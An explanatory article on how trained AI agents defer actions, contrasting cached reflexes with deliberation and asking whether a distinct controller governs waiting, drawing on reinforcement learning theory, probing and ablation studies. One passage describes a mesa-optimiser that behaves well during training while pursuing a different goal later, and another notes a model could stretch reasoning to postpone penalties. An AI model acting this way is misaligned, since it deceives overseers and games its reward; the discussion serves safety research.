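# Whether AI policies that defer actions need a distinct controller, and how deliberate deferral differs from reflex

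## What deferral, reflex and a distinct controller mean

In the study of artificial agents, deferral means not taking an available action now. Trained systems do this in many settings. A game-playing network may let a turn pass before making a move it cannot undo, and a language model may write pages of reasoning before it answers, or decline to answer at all. This restraint could come from a separate planning or control component that holds back the rest of the system, or ordinary training could produce it without such a component.

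*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) describes a small experiment that adapts the marshmallow test, a classic study of delayed gratification in children, for language models. Each episode lasts up to twenty steps, and at each step the agent replies either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earns 1 point and ends the episode, while waiting to the end earns 2. The agents waited to the end in more than 80% of episodes.

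Very different programs could reply "I wait" twenty times. One could print the phrase whatever its input, another could compare 2 with 1, and a third could start to eat at every step but have a second part that blocks the action. Asking the agent does not settle which mechanism it uses. The models wrote a short rationale before they acted, and their rationales for giving in tended to follow the role assigned in the prompt. Agents in the role of a child mostly cited craving, while agents in the role of a senior mostly cited costs and benefits. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore treat the rationales as more behaviour and draw no conclusion from them about internal causes.

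### Reasons to hold back

The marshmallow agent is an example of outcome waiting, where deferral is worthwhile because something better will be available later. Information waiting helps because further observations will arrive. For example, a surgeon might put off an operation until a scan comes back because the scan may change which operation is right. Thinking delay helps because the agent's own further computation improves its choice. When a chess player spends ten minutes on a move, the position stays the same and no new evidence comes in, but the player becomes more likely to find the best move.

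Abstention differs from deferral because no action has to follow later. In the Go/No-Go task, a standard laboratory test, people press a button for every letter except X. If only one letter in ten is an X, pressing becomes a habit, but the correct response to an X is still not to press.

*Deciding How To Decide* (Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, 2015) reviews research on human and animal choice and proposes that careful computation is worth the time it takes when the best available action is much better than a typical one and that time would bring little reward elsewhere. It approximates the net benefit of control as controllability (the gap between the best and typical actions) minus the average reward rate. By this measure, a creature in a rich environment where all options are about equally good should act without deliberating.

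These cases can look identical from outside, because an agent could use a no-op, an action that does nothing to the environment except let a time step pass, in any of them. An experimenter can distinguish them by changing the situation. Cancelling the later reward removes the reason for outcome waiting, and showing the missing observation at once removes the reason for information waiting. Giving the agent more computation per step should shorten thinking delay.

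### How a trained agent chooses

Many of the agents in this field come out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial, error and reward. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) sets out the usual formalism. At each moment the agent is in a state *s* (its situation), takes an action *a*, receives a numerical reward *r*(*s*, *a*) and moves to a new state. Its policy π is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows its policy:

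$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, 2 points that are twenty steps away count as about 1.64 now, which is more than the 1 point available immediately. With γ at 0.9, they count as about 0.24, so an agent that maximises value should eat at once. Patience in this sense depends on γ, which is set as part of the training problem, and doesn't require a faculty of self-restraint.

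An agent can learn its policy with or without a model of the environment, which predicts the state and reward that will follow an action. Model-based methods choose actions by predicting their consequences. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that model-free methods find a good policy by trial and error alone, without trying to learn a model. A model-free learner can come to wait for the second marshmallow because, over many episodes, waiting preceded the larger reward. It stores the result and can then choose to wait without predicting what will follow.

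In modern agents, the policy is usually a neural network. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. A recurrent network carries some of its internal activity from one time step to the next, so it has a memory and can continue a computation it began earlier. Some designs also run several internal rounds, or ticks, within each step. A language model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) per forward pass. Its chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before an answer or action. This text feeds back in as input, and writing it lets the model run more forward passes before it answers or acts.

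### Reflex and deliberation

A reflex, or cached response, is a response the agent produces from the current input and what training has stored, without working out consequences at the time of choice. Deliberation is computation at the time of choice that represents possible future actions or outcomes and can change what the agent does. A plan is a represented sequence of the agent's future actions. Search means generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating them and selecting the best.

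Speed is a poor guide to whether a response is deliberate or reflexive. A chess program can search thousands of positions in a fraction of a second, while a very large network may take longer to retrieve a stock answer. Psychologists have met the same problem with the popular division of the mind into a fast System 1 and a slow System 2. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, relay the objection that a longer response time may only mean more processing of the same kind.

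The difference is also one of degree. An agent may look one step ahead or thirty, compare two options or hundreds, and override its first inclination often or rarely. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, switched between planning and improvisation within a single programming task, and even from one token to the next. In some examples, the paper's criteria did not clearly show which the model was doing.

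Ashton and Franklin argue that behaviour can have a purpose without planning. They use a definition from legal philosophy, in which an agent intends X if it wants X, believes that its action might bring X about, and acts because of that belief. A model-free agent that earned reward for X has something like the want. Training made the action more likely because the action tended to produce X, and this history might stand in for the belief. They concede that they may be stretching the word, since the agent cannot predict what its action will do. They conclude with a weaker claim, that one can perhaps call such an agent intentional only together with the environment that trained it. The weaker claim is enough for deferral, since past episodes can shape an agent to wait reliably and, in a sense, for the sake of the 2 points.

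Their argument relies on describing a trained model-free policy as looking up an action, which looks doubtful. "Model-free" describes the training, and a large network may learn any computation that raises its reward, including prediction. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under the influence of those plans. They report that a network trained without a model on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban meets all three conditions.

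So the behaviour leaves the matter open, and so does the name of the training method. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make the general point with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle, yet it computes nothing; the person who designed it did the searching. Training, likewise, can do the work in advance by tuning good habits, or it can produce a network that does some of the work itself at run time. Their toy model of this trade-off takes *P* as the total optimisation power that training can spend, in bits (one bit halves the set of candidate policies). The trained network applies *x* bits at the time of choice, and training must spend *f*(*x*) to build a network capable of that. If the environment contains *N* situations, each of which needs a policy of its own, then each situation receives

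$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As *N* grows, each tuned habit gets a smaller share of the tuning, while run-time search remains just as useful. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the assumption that no two situations share a policy is crude. Still, the model fits the easy cases: simple rules solve tic-tac-toe, whereas the best chess programs of 2019 searched. It also suggests that a network trained only on the marshmallow task, where the right answer is the same at every step, would probably deliberate little. Hubinger and colleagues expect pressure to answer quickly to favour stored habits, and recurrent memory to favour search.

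Safety researchers care about the difference because a network that searches has a goal, which may differ from what training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. During training, it earns the same reward whether it has learned to seek doors or red things. In mazes with blue doors and other red objects, it may navigate expertly to the wrong target. In the extreme case they describe, a network with the wrong goal behaves as if it had the right one during training and pursues its own goal later. This would be outcome waiting, and a long run of good behaviour would look the same whether it came from habit or from such a plan. The argument was theoretical, and they saw no dangerous example among the systems of 2019.

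### What would count as a controller

Sripada (2021), in *The atoms of self-control*, uses the ancient image of a charioteer to analyze restraint as one part of the mind holding back another. The driver is the controller, the horses are the states under control, and the reins are the means by which the driver regulates them. Sripada identifies the horses with "response pulses", states that last some hundreds of milliseconds and produce their response unless something intervenes. He treats stopping as an act in itself, citing studies of tasks such as Go/No-Go, according to which people who withhold a button press engage a separate inhibitory process. The driver, on his account, is a set of executive mechanisms that have access to working memory, monitor for conflict with current goals, estimate whether control is worthwhile, and intervene once the evidence for doing so crosses a threshold.

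This theory is about people, and a trained network need not divide up in the same way. But it shows that claiming control means claiming that a default response would otherwise have occurred and that something separate from the default stopped it. In the marshmallow agent, "I wait" may itself be the default, in which case nothing had to be stopped for the agent to wait.

Boureau and colleagues use "controller" loosely for any system that chooses actions, including habits, and in that sense every agent has one. The dispute about deferral concerns a distinct controller, meaning a component that researchers can locate, that governs deferral across several tasks, and whose removal abolishes deferral but spares other skills. A gate is an internal variable or component whose state determines whether the agent acts now or continues to wait or compute. A network could have a gate for one game without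 having a distinct controller, and it could plan without either. Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a mesa-optimiser as a "subagent" inside the network, because the term refers to the whole network when it runs a search. Failure to find a distinct controller would therefore not rule out internal planning.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of strong evidence for a distinct controller. It describes an agent built from two recurrent networks of equal size with the same inputs. One network produces initial action probabilities, under a penalty that keeps it simple. The other can overwrite them, under a penalty that grows with the size of the change. After training on a navigation task with one common goal and one rare goal, only the overriding network represented the current goal. When the experimenters removed that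 network, the agent could still navigate, but it ignored the instruction and went to the common destination. The task involves no waiting, and the designers built in the division between the networks. But a claim that deferral has a distinct controller would also need to identify a specific part of the system and show that removing it impairs deferral while leaving other abilities intact.

### Reading and editing a network

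A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers its units take on during a forward pass. A linear probe scores each possible answer *k* as $l_k = w_k^T g$, where *g* is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a learned list of weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues used linear probes to read where their Sokoban agent would later step. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw picture of the board, because a probe can sometimes compute an answer that the network never did.

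A successful probe shows that a network contains certain information, but not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its distant outputs, though the model plans nothing. Hanna and Ameisen also tested language models that read the opening sentence of a story and wrote a second one introducing an animal. From activations at the last token of the prompt, a probe predicted the coming animal fairly well in some models. But when they swapped in the activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the output changed to that animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases. The information the probe found evidently had little effect on the output, though the test is not conclusive because the models could still draw on earlier words of the prompt, which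 the swap left alone.

Other studies support this. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer on 74 percent of the trials that the model got wrong. However, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions that probe accuracy on failed trials does not identify what produced the wrong choice. In the marshmallow task, the agent's input includes the step number, so a probe might well find a countdown to the reward even in an agent that waits purely out of habit.

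Interventions give better evidence because they change the activations and test how the network's behaviour changes. Hanna and Ameisen's swap was an example of activation patching, which replaces activations from one input with those from another. A change in behaviour shows that the replaced activity contributes causally, though only for the chosen pair of inputs and the chosen measure, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes. Steering shifts activations along a chosen direction. One of the data sets in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) pairs smaller immediate rewards with larger delayed ones, with instructions to favour one or the other, and the contrast can supply a direction for impatience. If steering along it makes a model choose the earlier reward, the direction influences patience. It may still not be the mechanism of patience,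 because steering can alter several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns.

Ablation means removing or silencing a part and checking which abilities are lost. Damage almost anywhere can disturb behaviour, so the experimenter needs comparisons. Hanna and Ameisen also silenced randomly chosen features, which only occasionally did harm. Comparing deferral with the agent's other skills is a better test for a distinct controller, because a lesion that stops both waiting and playing doesn't show that the damaged part is specific to waiting.

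### Four rival explanations

Cached waiting is the simplest explanation of any deferral. The agent waits when it meets certain inputs because training has linked them to waiting. It should do well in familiar situations and keep waiting for a while after the delayed reward has vanished, until further training removes the habit. Extra time to compute should not help it. Internally, there should be a fairly direct route from recognised cues to the action. Probes may still find information about the future, but editing that information should not change the behaviour. If training varied the size of the reward and displayed it, the agent can look flexible in the behavioural test because it has a cached response to the display.

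An agent with a learned plan and no gate works out what its actions lead to, and waiting is either a step in its plan or a side effect of a plan that is not finished yet. This would show in new situations, where the agent should adjust to changed consequences without retraining. It may also improve with more computation. Researchers should be able to read future actions from its activations and redirect the agent by editing those activations. They should not find a separate switch for waiting, so removing any part that the deferral depends on should also damage the planning.

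Training might also produce a gate without being designed to. The agent's timing would then depend on some internal quantity, perhaps its uncertainty or how far the plan has settled. Behaviour alone will rarely distinguish this agent from one without a gate, since both can pause longer over harder problems. Intervening on the gate can help tell them apart, because it should be possible to make the agent act early on whatever choice it has reached so far, or keep waiting after its choice is ready. If the same component governs waiting in several tasks, and removing it leaves the agent's other skills intact, it can be called a distinct controller.

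Finally, the designer may have built the controller in. Ashton and Franklin describe the "shield", a structure between an agent and its environment that blocks forbidden actions, often using its own model of the world. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, an agent whose network contains a tree search by design. In such systems the component's location is known from the design, but its presence is no evidence that training would have produced it. The component also may not do its intended job, because the rest of the network may learn to wait by itself and leave the added part unused. Researchers can find out by training the same agent with and without it.

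## What theory says waiting and thinking require

Cached waiting needs very little machinery. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or wait ten steps and collect 2. With a discount factor of γ per step, the later reward is worth 2γ¹⁰ at the start. If γ is 0.95, that comes to about 1.20 and waiting is better. If γ is 0.90, it comes to about 0.70 and the agent should take the 1. The two options are equal when γ is about 0.933.

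*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) interprets the discount factor γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. If γ is 0.933, the agent has an even chance of lasting ten steps, so a reward of 2 in ten steps is worth the same as a certain reward of 1 now. On this interpretation, an impatient agent acts as if each step carried a high risk of ending the episode.

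Experiments suggest that people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount differently, dividing a reward that is *t* steps away by 1 + *kt*. This is known as hyperbolic discounting. With *k* at 0.2, the 2 points in ten steps are worth 0.67, so the animal takes the 1 point available now. If both rewards move twenty steps further away, the smaller is worth 0.20 and the larger 0.29, so the animal prefers to wait, but it will change its mind as the rewards get closer. This reversal follows from the shape of the curve, though it looks like a struggle between a patient part and an impulsive part. Fedus and colleagues approximated the curve in a model-free agent that learns many sets of values, each with its own γ, and combines them. Such a reversal is therefore weak evidence for a controller that sometimes fails.

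### A table that learns to wait

Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps a table with one number, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for each action in each state. The number estimates the total discounted reward that will follow. After each step, the agent moves the entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best entry in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

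The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. To keep the arithmetic short, let α be 1, so that each new estimate replaces the old one. Let γ be 0.95. The state is the number of steps waited so far. In states 0 to 9, the agent can either wait or take the reward of 1 and end the episode. In state 10, it collects the reward of 2.

All entries start at zero, and the agent sometimes acts at random in order to explore. It soon learns that taking earns 1 in every state it has reached so far. Waiting one step and then taking is worth only 0.95, so at first the agent prefers to take at once. Eventually it happens to wait ten times in a row and reaches state 10, which would occur about once in 1,024 attempts if it chose evenly between the two actions. The only useful change from that episode is that the entry for taking in state 10 becomes 2. The next time the agent waits in state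 9, the entry for waiting there becomes 0.95 × 2, or 1.9. On a later run, the entry for waiting in state 8 becomes 1.805. Each complete wait updates one earlier state in this way, and after eleven of them the entry for waiting in state 0 reaches 1.197. From then on, the agent waits whenever it isn't exploring.

The agent never predicts anything. Its table doesn't record that state 1 follows state 0, or that the reward at the end is 2. The agent also doesn't need a gate. It compares 1.197 with 1 just as it would compare the values of turning left and turning right, and no impulse to take the 1 has to be held back. But if the experimenter cancels the later reward, the agent adjusts slowly. The correction also travels back one state per episode, so the agent needs eleven episodes before taking the 1 has the higher value at the outset.

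The table also gives a different answer at each point of the delay. These are the values of waiting to the end, to compare with the 1 that the agent could take instead:

| Steps left | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 1.40 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 1.47 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.80 |

With γ at 0.90, the agent does not wait when it faces the full ten-step delay, but it would wait out the last six steps if it started four steps in. An observer who saw only the second case might conclude that the agent is generally patient.

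### Thinking as an action

Thinking delay is harder to explain this way, because an agent gets nothing extra from the world by pausing to think. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Josiah Hanna and Nicholas Corrado ask why an agent that learns only from reward would stop to think. They extend the Markov decision process, the usual formalism of states, actions and rewards, to a *thought Markov decision process*.

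The extended model has a thought state τ, which describes the agent's internal condition, alongside the environment state *s*. A thought action *c* changes τ but not *s*, and earns no reward. The thought transition function, $p_{\mathcal T}(s, \tau, c)$, determines the next thought state. At each step the agent either thinks or acts on the environment, but not both, and its policy depends on *s* and τ. Each value of τ therefore defines a sub-policy, a complete way of behaving, and a thought action can switch the agent from one sub-policy to another. In a language model, the thought state is the reasoning text written so far, and each new token of reasoning is a thought action.

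Suppose a thought would change τ to τ′. The agent should think if the discounted value after the thought exceeds the value of every available external action:

$$\gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') > \max_{a}\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[v_\pi(s',\tau)\right]\right\}$$

Hanna and Corrado study this choice under policy iteration, an idealised learning procedure that alternates between computing the current policy's value in every state and improving the policy by switching each state to whichever action looks best under those values. They prove (Theorem 5) that if the improvement step switches a state from an external action to a thought, the old policy must have been worth more from τ′ than from τ. The improvement step chose the thought because its discounted value was higher than that of every external action, including the one the old policy would have taken. Since discounting shrinks a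 positive value, the value before discounting was larger still.

By the theorem, any thought that learning selects leads to a better sub-policy. The converse doesn't hold, because a better sub-policy may not be worth the extra step. By the same reasoning, each thought in a chain that learning has selected leads to a better sub-policy than the one before. Thinking stops when the next improvement would be too small to make up for one more step of discounting. In this model, the agent decides when to stop thinking by comparing values, so it doesn't need a supervisor to make that decision.

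Proposition 4 states that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. The proof supposes that some optimal policy thinks for *k* steps before it makes a move. Thinking gives no reward, so the policy must move eventually, and the delay multiplies the value of that move and the later ones by γᵏ. The agent could get a higher value by making the same moves without the delay, so the original policy was not optimal. This does not contradict the points above, because a thought in this model can't bring new information. It can only give access to a better response, and an optimal policy already has the best response stored for every state.

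### Thinking that appears and then fades

A ten-state example shows how both results can hold. The states form a line with a goal at the right end, γ is 0.9, and there are two thought states. The initial policy always moves the agent away from the goal in τ₀ and towards it in τ₁. After one round of policy improvement, an agent in τ₀ first thinks, switching to τ₁, and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it goes straight to the goal if it starts nearby but still thinks first if it starts far away. After ten rounds, it walks right without thinking, wherever it starts.

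The agent stops thinking first in the states nearest the goal and later in those further back, because it learns to act well without thinking in that order, as it did in the waiting table. Right beside the goal, one move earns the reward, so thinking would only delay it. Further back, moving right is worthwhile only if the agent will act well in the next state without having thought. Each round of improvement extends the range of states where it does.

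After the first round, τ is close to being a gate, because the agent mostly thinks in τ₀ and moves in τ₁. However, Hanna and Corrado wrote τ into the problem themselves. During learning, the agent started using τ and later stopped.

An agent with one attempt at a task can act immediately or think for one step first. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the thought raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.3 for acting immediately. If the agent already succeeds with probability 0.75, the thought still raises its chance to 0.8, but the delay reduces the value to 0.72, so the agent should act immediately. For an agent that starts at 0.3, reaching 0.8 is worth up to nine steps of thinking. As training improves the agent's immediate response, that number falls to zero.

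The two kinds of deferral differ mainly in whether they stay useful once the agent is fully trained. In the waiting example, 1.20 is greater than 1 however well the agent has learned, so outcome waiting can remain optimal. Thinking delay helps only while the immediate policy is imperfect. If a fully trained agent still pauses in a familiar situation, either the environment rewards the pause or the agent has not stored the right response.

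Thinking can also help an agent learn by making rewards easier to find. Suppose that an untrained agent reaches a goal with probability at least *p*₀ in its usual thought state and at least *p*₁ in a better one, and that it chooses the thought leading to the better state with probability at least *p*꜀. Hanna and Corrado show that thought actions lower a known bound on the difficulty of the learning problem if *p*꜀ × *p*₁ exceeds *p*₀. For example, if *p*₀ is 0.01 and *p*₁ is 0.2, *p*꜀ must exceed 0.05.

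### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that the world doesn't change while the agent thinks. Hanna and Corrado say this suits board games and text, but a car keeps moving while its driver decides. In a changing world, a pause can do harm, or it can bring new observations, in which case the agent is waiting for information as well as thinking. The model also discounts a thought as much as a physical action, although thoughts may be much quicker. If a thought takes a tenth of the time, the discount factor should be 0.9^0.1, or about 0.99. A thought that raises the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.8 then gives a discounted value of about 0.79, which is more than the 0.75 from acting immediately, so the agent should think after all.

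Rewards must not be negative, because otherwise thinking can become procrastination. If every available action leads to a penalty of 10, delaying by one thought discounts the penalty to 9 and a second thought discounts it to 8.1. An agent that thinks forever never incurs the penalty, even though thinking has not improved its choice of action. A language model that loses points for wrong answers could in principle use long reasoning for the same purpose. The theory also assumes that some positive reward is always within reach, which rules out states where the agent would be indifferent between thinking and acting.

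Hanna and Corrado also assume that thoughts are deterministic, meaning that the same thought in the same situation always leads to the same thought state. In a language model, the choice of the next token may be random, but the chosen token's effect on the text is fixed. This assumption matters less than the others because, if the effects were random, the condition for thinking would use the average value over the possible thought states.

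Proposition 4 also assumes that the policy can store any response to any situation, which real networks can't do. The transformer, the design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer with limited numerical precision that answers immediately can solve only the problems that very shallow circuits can solve. With *T* steps of written reasoning, it can solve any problem that a circuit of size *T* can solve.

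Experiments with small transformers in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) fit this limit. The task was to combine a long sequence of elements of a mathematical group, which is like tracking the order of a deck through many shuffles. With a chain of thought, the networks answered perfectly at every input length. Without one, their accuracy fell to a predicted ceiling once the input became too long for their depth, and reinforcement learning made no difference. Filler tokens or a restatement of the question can't lift accuracy above the ceiling either. For problems like these, a fixed network's immediate policy stays imperfect however long it trains, so training may never remove the need for a thinking delay.

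### What the agent must be able to do beforehand

In the ten-state example, τ₁ already contained a good policy before learning began. If both sub-policies had been equally bad, thinking would not have helped, and the agent would not have learned to do it. This is why Hanna and Corrado stress policy initialisation, meaning what the agent can do at the start of reinforcement learning.

They looked for this precondition in eleven open-source language models by asking each to add five four-digit numbers. In one condition the model had to give the total directly, and in the other the prompt also contained the running partial sums. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 7.2 percent without the partial sums and from 28.5 to 96.1 percent with them. Llama-2-7b, for example, rose from 0 to 48.8 percent, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 0.9 to 95.2 percent.

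The experiment favors thinking more than it may appear to, because the experimenters supplied the correct partial sums and the model only had to add the last number. This establishes that these models would do better from a good thought state, which is the precondition in Theorem 5. It doesn't show how often they would reach that state themselves, and Hanna and Corrado didn't train them further.

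They did train agents in a second experiment, on a five-by-five grid. An agent could move or output the letter A, B or C, which did not affect the grid. In pre-training, a transformer imitated a player that went to the lower right corner after an A and to the upper left corner after a B, and switched between these two tasks at random. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the transformer for a new task, visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left.

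The pre-trained agent that could output letters learned much faster than the others. Agents without pre-training never learned the task, with or without letters, because they practically never found the reward. The successful agent at first used about 30 percent of its steps to output letters. This fell to about 15 percent, or about two letters in an ideal 14-step episode. When Hanna and Corrado watched a trained agent, it output A, walked to the lower right corner, output B and walked to the upper left. Its thinking had become efficient but had not disappeared, whereas Proposition 4 would require an optimal policy not to think at all.

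A pre-trained agent that could not use letters also learned, though more slowly. Hanna and Corrado found that ordinary moves could function as thoughts. After two or three steps down in a row, for instance, the network tended to keep going to the lower right corner. The moves changed the agent's later behaviour as well as its position, and a network's apparently pointless steps, such as pacing in Sokoban, might do the same.

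Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested initialisation more directly in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two small language models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama only about 30. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its results and back out of failed attempts, while Llama rarely did.

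They then fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before its reinforcement learning, and it matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples that contained the habits but ended in wrong answers worked equally well. After fine-tuning on equally long chains of placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 percent. So Llama had lacked a useful way to use the time, not the time itself or correct answers. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the habits once Llama had them. The direct comparison covers one game and two small models, but it comes closer to a causal test than the addition experiment.

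In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a block of reasoning. They trained the models only in the mode without one and based the reward only on whether the final answer was correct. On 90 competition mathematics problems, the largest model's accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.43, and its responses grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens as it increasingly reasoned inside its answers. To see where the gain came from, they identified eight directions in each layer's activations that separated the original model's two modes. While the trained model wrote its answers, they reset the activations along those directions to the original model's values. This removed 75 percent of the gain, while resetting the eight directions along which the activations varied most removed 22 percent.

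With only two responses per problem, these percentages are rough, but they suggest that training mostly restored access to a way of reasoning the model already had, much as the agent in the ten-state example learned to enter τ₁. Unlike the theory's discounted reward, a reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't penalize length, so γ is in effect 1. The proof of Proposition 4 fails without discounting, because a needless thought doesn't lower the return and training therefore doesn't discourage it.

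### What a general agent must know

None of the agents so far needed to predict the world, but each had only one task or a few closely related ones. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent with a wide enough range of goals must learn how its environment works. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities, the chances that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

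Their theorem applies to an agent that receives a goal along with its observations. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and *n* is its depth. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Given such an agent, one can recover each transition probability *P* from its choices alone, with an error of at most

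$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with *P* = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound falls from about 0.24 at depth 11 to about 0.07 at depth 101. An agent that can handle deeper goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an action opens a door with an unknown probability. The experimenter sets a goal that the agent can meet by pressing one button first and then seeing the door open at most *k* times in 100 attempts, or by pressing another button first and then seeing it open more than *k* times. A competent agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. The experimenter varies *k* and notes where the agent switches buttons. If it switches near 70, the door opens about 70 percent of the time. An agent without any information about the door would be extremely unlikely to make these choices well.

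The result doesn't extend to agents that are optimal only for immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from such an agent's policy. The theorem doesn't cover the waiting table either. The table has a ten-step horizon but only a single goal, and all we can infer from its entry for state 0 is that waiting beats taking.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the bound.

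*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that see only part of their environment. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the original condition is too demanding. It proves that any suboptimal agent that is deterministic and responds only to the current state and goal will exceed any fixed failure bound once goals become deep enough. The theorem still holds at a given depth, but real agents are likely to be competent in some areas and poor in others. The paper therefore certifies one transition at a time and guarantees an accurate model only where the agent performs well. An agent might then understand the consequences of waiting in one part of its environment but not in another.

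Richens and colleagues point out that these theorems prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The experimenter extracts the model. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal would pass the same test, even though using it would involve no prediction at the time of choice. Such a table would be a reflex by definition, but it would still contain a world model in their sense. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so the table would soon become impossible to store. That is a practical reason to expect very general agents to compute their answers, but it isn't part of the proof.

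The theorem doesn't show that an agent with a world model also needs a distinct controller. It treats the agent as a function from histories and goals to actions, and assumes nothing about its internal structure. The world model's information could be spread over every weight in the network, and those same weights could determine all the agent's actions, including when it waits. An agent with a separate planner and a switch for waiting would also satisfy the theorem.

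## Agents trained with and without a component for waiting or planning

The waiting-table agent learned to defer without a gate, but its task had only eleven states and one reward to wait for. For harder tasks, researchers have trained agents with different learning rules or architectures and compared how well they wait. If an agent with a built-in controller scores higher than one without, the controller helped under that training, but better training might have made it unnecessary. An agent that never learns to wait may never have discovered that waiting leads to reward. The waiting-table agent, for example, had nothing to learn from until it happened to wait out the whole delay.

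### Apes, ravens and learned value

The simplest learner comes from *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018), which simulated two experiments where animals appeared to plan. In the first, by Mulcahy and Call (2006), orangutans and bonobos learned to use a tube or a hook to get food from an apparatus. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose between the right tool and three useless objects, and sent it to another room for 1 or 14 hours. An ape that had chosen correctly could use the tool when it came back. In the second, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) taught ravens to put a stone into an apparatus, or hand a bottle cap to a person, for food. The ravens then had to choose the right object 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use it. In some trials, the options also included a small piece of food.

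Both teams concluded that their animals planned flexibly. Lind asked whether associative learning, which adjusts stored values after each experience, would produce the same choices. His simulated animals store two kinds of value. One, *v*(*S* → *B*), is the value of responding to stimulus *S* with behaviour *B*. The other, *w*(*S*), is the learned value of the stimulus itself. When the animal sees *S*, does *B* and then meets a new stimulus *S*′, both values change:

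$$\Delta v(S \to B) = \alpha\left[u(S') + w(S') - v(S \to B)\right]$$

$$\Delta w(S) = \alpha\left[u(S') + w(S') - w(S)\right]$$

Here *u* is a stimulus's inborn value, which is high for food and zero for a stone, and α is the learning rate. Because of *w*, a stimulus that regularly leads to food becomes rewarding in its own right, which psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. For instance, a rabbit that has often heard a click before being fed will learn to do things that produce only the click.

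Lind set α to 0.2, the large food reward to 6 and the small one to 2, and started every *v* at 1. Suppose a raven takes the stone, meets the apparatus, uses the stone and gets the large reward. On the first trial, the apparatus has no learned value yet, so the value of taking the stone falls from 1 to 0.8. The food then raises the apparatus's value from 0 to 1.2. On the second trial, taking the stone leads to something worth 1.2, so its value rises to 0.88. If we ignore the simulation's small penalty for each behaviour, the value of taking the stone passes 2, the value of the small reward, on the sixth trial and reaches about 3.9 on the tenth.

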